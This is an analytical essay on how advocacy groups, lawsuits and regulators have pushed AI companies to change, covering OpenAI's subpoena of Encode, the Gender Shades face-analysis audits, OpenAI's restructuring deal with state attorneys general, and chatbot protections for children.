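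In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained why the company had subpoenaed Encode. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, that several organisations had begun opposing OpenAI's restructuring at around the same time, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding any of this. He added that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. It was reasonable to ask about Musk's money in a lawsuit against him, and he had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state safety bill.

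Encode denied having Musk's funding, objected to the request and refused to hand over the messages. According to Calvin, OpenAI never replied. The subpoena did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed the month after the deputy's visit. Calvin's account brought Encode sympathetic coverage, and Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's conduct.

Johnston said that insurers, citing the dispute with OpenAI, refused to cover The Midas Project against claims over what it published. A watchdog without such insurance may have to drop a true story because it cannot afford to defend it in court. Sources may also stop talking to a group if they think a company could obtain their messages. Former employees have the most to fear from that, and their testimony is among the hardest evidence for a small group to replace.

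## Do campaigns change what companies do?

A small group can make an AI company's existing practice harder to maintain, though it cannot order the company to change a product. It can publish an unfavorable comparison with the company's rivals, help injured people sue for damages, persuade a regulator to take up its complaint, or appeal to people the company needs, such as employees and customers.

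Employees have a lot of leverage because skilled AI staff are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But the employees organised that campaign themselves, so it is weak evidence that an outside group could start one. Customers are less reliable allies. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Adam Raine had used that model, and his parents have sued OpenAI, blaming the model's design for his death.

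### The Gender Shades audit

The clearest measurements of how companies respond to public criticism come from face analysis. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of whether products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs of African and European members of parliament. The products made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but misclassified between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

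Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
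| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Microsoft also explained publicly how it had changed its training data and testing, which makes it more likely that the audit caused the improvement.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody tested them in 2017, so we don't know how much they improved. If Amazon's error rate had been 50 per cent that year, for example, it would have improved by about 19 points without any publicity, slightly more than IBM did. The auditors also did not choose at random which companies to name.

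*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence against the possibility that the named companies had tuned their products to the auditors' photographs. Its tests, run in October 2019, used new photographs of 80 celebrities. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 points for Amazon, which the 2019 follow-up had named. For Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited for this task, the gap was 19 points.

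However, when Raji and colleagues tested the same products on estimating people's ages, Microsoft and Amazon each had a gap of about 29 points. The companies seem to have fixed the problem that auditors publicised and neglected a similar one. An advocacy group that publishes a test should therefore expect companies to improve on that test, and should choose its questions accordingly.

Better accuracy may not be what campaigners want most, because a product that recognises darker-skinned faces more reliably could also help police to watch people with darker skin. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, finds that auditors rarely accompany their results with demands for systemic change. Audits had given Amazon's critics evidence, but the company suspended police use of its face recognition product only in June 2020, when the protests over George Floyd's murder made the issue urgent.

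### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, which capped investors' profits and was controlled by the non-profit. In December 2024 it proposed turning this arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a social purpose against shareholders' interests. The new corporation would run the business, while the non-profit would hold a stake in it and do charitable work in areas such as health and education.

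The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan because they supervise charities in their states. This gave campaigners two regulators to persuade. Fortune reports that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to get all the money from a $40 billion funding round, so it had a strong reason to settle with the attorneys general.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California foundations, unions and community groups, wanted the public to get full value for the non-profit's assets. In April 2025 it asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the conversion until OpenAI had transferred that value to independent non-profits. The coalition estimated the value at up to $300 billion, according to Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that started as a non-profit,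 had set a precedent. After moving its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of former OpenAI employees, legal and AI experts and non-profit representatives, wrote to both attorneys general the same month. Encode's Nathan Calvin was a lead author of the letter. The group wanted the non-profit to keep control of the technology, and argued that "no sale price can compensate for loss of control", NBC DFW reports. EyesOnOpenAI's petition, by contrast, would have let the company convert once it had paid.

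On 5 May OpenAI announced that its non-profit would stay in control. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) report in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that Sam Altman told employees the company had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general's offices. Companies rarely credit their critics so directly, but Altman may have preferred thanking civic leaders to admitting that regulators had forced the decision.

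The May announcement changed less than it seemed to. The finance chief of SoftBank, which was leading the funding round, said that "nothing has really changed", according to the newsletter Obsolete. The corporation's directors would still have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain responded by proposing specific remedies, including a clause in the corporation's founding document that would put the mission ahead of profit. In August both campaigns and the Midas Project published an open letter in which more than 100 signatories asked OpenAI seven questions, including what would happen to the profit caps (Encode, *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions*, 2025).

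The attorneys general agreed to the restructuring in October. California Attorney General (2025) sets out California's terms in a signed memorandum.

| Issue | What campaigners wanted | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Not For Private Gain: the non-profit keeps direct control | The non-profit appoints the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model's release |
| Mission and profit | Not For Private Gain: the mission comes before profit | Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security, but can weigh profit on other matters |
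| Profit caps | Not For Private Gain: keep them | Abolished |
| Value of the assets | EyesOnOpenAI: an official valuation and transfer of the full amount | OpenAI's own foundation gets about 26 per cent of the company, worth $130 billion |
| Independence | EyesOnOpenAI: independent non-profits hold the assets | Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the corporation's board |

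Not For Private Gain got more of what it wanted than EyesOnOpenAI did. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. EyesOnOpenAI praised Bonta for listening but remained concerned about the valuation and the independence of OpenAI's foundation, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*.

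How much the campaigners won depends on the starting point. The final deal gave the non-profit the power to appoint directors and stop dangerous releases, which it would not have had under the December 2024 plan. But it lost direct management of the business and the right to govern artificial general intelligence, both of which it had under OpenAI's existing structure. A company that opens with an extreme plan can make a later compromise look like a victory for its critics. The non-profit may be reluctant to use its new powers, because all but one of its directors also sat on the corporation's board when the deal closed.

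The clause on safety decisions is the best evidence that a small group influenced the terms. Not For Private Gain had suggested a broader version in May, when OpenAI's plan contained nothing like it. But the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had sought to put the safety mission first since she opened her review in October 2024, six months before the April letters. The department also credits Jennings and Bonta with prompting OpenAI's May reversal. Campaigners probably did more to strengthen the attorneys general's demands than to start their reviews. OpenAI did take its critics seriously, and it subpoenaed several of them.

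EyesOnOpenAI claims more credit, with Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) calling it one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation and OpenAI's reversal. The coalition asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal. In July, Aguilar and Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) reported that his office had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI. They also argue that no independent appraiser confirmed the foundation got a fair price. Delaware did hire an independent adviser, the investment bank Moelis, to analyse the deal, but the state's announcement gives no valuation.

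### Chatbots and children

Companies have also changed their chatbots for children since 2024, usually soon after a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

| Date | Pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI adds a suicide-prevention pop-up and new limits for minors |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI, and the state's attorney general opens an inquiry | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
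| August 2025 | A watchdog group publishes tests of ChatGPT; the Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative publish their Character.AI test; federal regulators question seven companies; parents testify in Congress | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | Senators propose a ban on AI companions for minors; California enacts SB 243 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
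| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; OpenAI joins Common Sense Media's ballot measure | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages |
| June 2026 | 42 states subpoena OpenAI | None announced that month |
| August 2026 | California's legislature passes SB 1119 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |

All the changes up to October 2025 came before SB 243 took effect. Two went further than that law, which does not require companies to bar minors from open-ended conversations, as Character.AI decided to do, or to estimate users' ages. These changes were voluntary in the sense that no statute required them, but both companies were facing lawsuits that could have cost them large sums.

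The law explains more of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announces break reminders and notices that the chatbot is AI, both similar to duties already in SB 243. The law did not yet require the other features when OpenAI released the product on 18 August. For example, OpenAI automatically uses this version for anyone it estimates to be under 18, and the chatbot is meant to avoid using romantic language or implying that it has feelings.

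The table cannot show which kind of pressure worked, because companies usually faced several kinds at once. Character.AI announced its ban about eight weeks after the campaigners' test and one day after the senators proposed theirs. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, which could include the campaigners' work, but it did not single that work out. A newsroom can also apply the same pressure as an advocacy group. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025, after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed "sensual" exchanges with children.

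Some changes may have been under way already. A company can write a new warning in a day, but a system that estimates ages takes months to build. Companies may also save good news for the week of a hearing. OpenAI had commercial reasons to make a version for teenagers too. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* that help with homework could make the company's products easier to sell to schools.

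New York's attorney general served the June subpoena on behalf of the 42 states, days after OpenAI filed for an IPO (Harvey, 2026). The states wanted documents on how ChatGPT protects its users (Mealha, 2026). OpenAI had to worry about investors as well as fines, so the subpoena may have made the new version more urgent. But the company had already been adding protections for teenagers for almost a year.

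The attorneys general of California and Delaware also used the restructuring to press OpenAI on safety. In September 2025 they told its board that recent deaths were "unacceptable". The day before they approved the restructuring, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in mental-health crises, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The timing suggests that the need for their approval gave OpenAI an extra incentive to make these changes. But California's memorandum requires OpenAI only to "continue" reducing risks to teenagers, so it adds no specific duty.

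Advocates could learn more by copying the face-analysis audits and adding the missing measurements. They could give ten chatbots the same prompts, publish the results for five chosen at random, and retest all ten three months later. If the five named chatbots improved much more than the others, publicity would be the likely cause. They should privately warn the makers of the other five about anything immediately dangerous, even though this would weaken the comparison.

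A new feature may also fail to protect children. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) warns that age prediction has limits and that parental controls work only if both parent and teenager opt in. Ortutay reports that in the watchdog group's 2025 test of ChatGPT's earlier safeguards, the chatbot usually warned researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers against risky behaviour, but then gave them detailed plans for drug use or calorie-restricted diets.

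### Whether voluntary changes replace laws

Some advocates fear that companies make changes like these to avoid stricter laws. When OpenAI published a child safety plan in April 2026, Josh Golin called it "half-measures in an attempt to quiet public outrage" in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). He told the company to get out of the way of state legislation. A month later OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a federal bill. Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026) says the endorsement showed the bill's momentum but did nothing to make OpenAI's own products safer.

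Events in autumn 2025 give this fear some support. OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September, and two weeks later Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter of California's two chatbot bills. But he objected to the bill's wording, and there is no sign that the parental controls influenced him. In 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119 about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, so that voluntary change did not prevent a law.

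Other advocates treat companies' voluntary measures as the minimum that legislation should require. When opponents warned that the RAISE Act would drive AI developers out of New York, Encode answered that the act's requirements were largely consistent with what companies had already promised to do. A company that already estimates its users' ages would likewise find it hard to tell legislators that age estimation is impossible.

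The law can then require more than a company has already done. So (2026) reports in *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* that ChatGPT for Teens left the chatbot's long-term memory on unless a parent turned it off, which a lawyer at Fairplay called "a major gap in safety". SB 1119 reverses that default for younger teenagers.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary protections. On 14 October 2025, the day after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax some of the restrictions it had introduced to protect users' mental health and would allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI could make this change, which did not apply to minors, without anyone else's permission.

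Meetali Jain runs Tech Justice Law, which has represented many bereaved families. She told So that nobody can make companies keep their promises while the companies regulate themselves, and she called for independent testing. Her claim is a little too strong, because American consumer-protection law lets officials sue a company that misleads customers about its safeguards. But the officials would have to prove that the company broke a specific promise, and without outside tests they might not find out about the breach.
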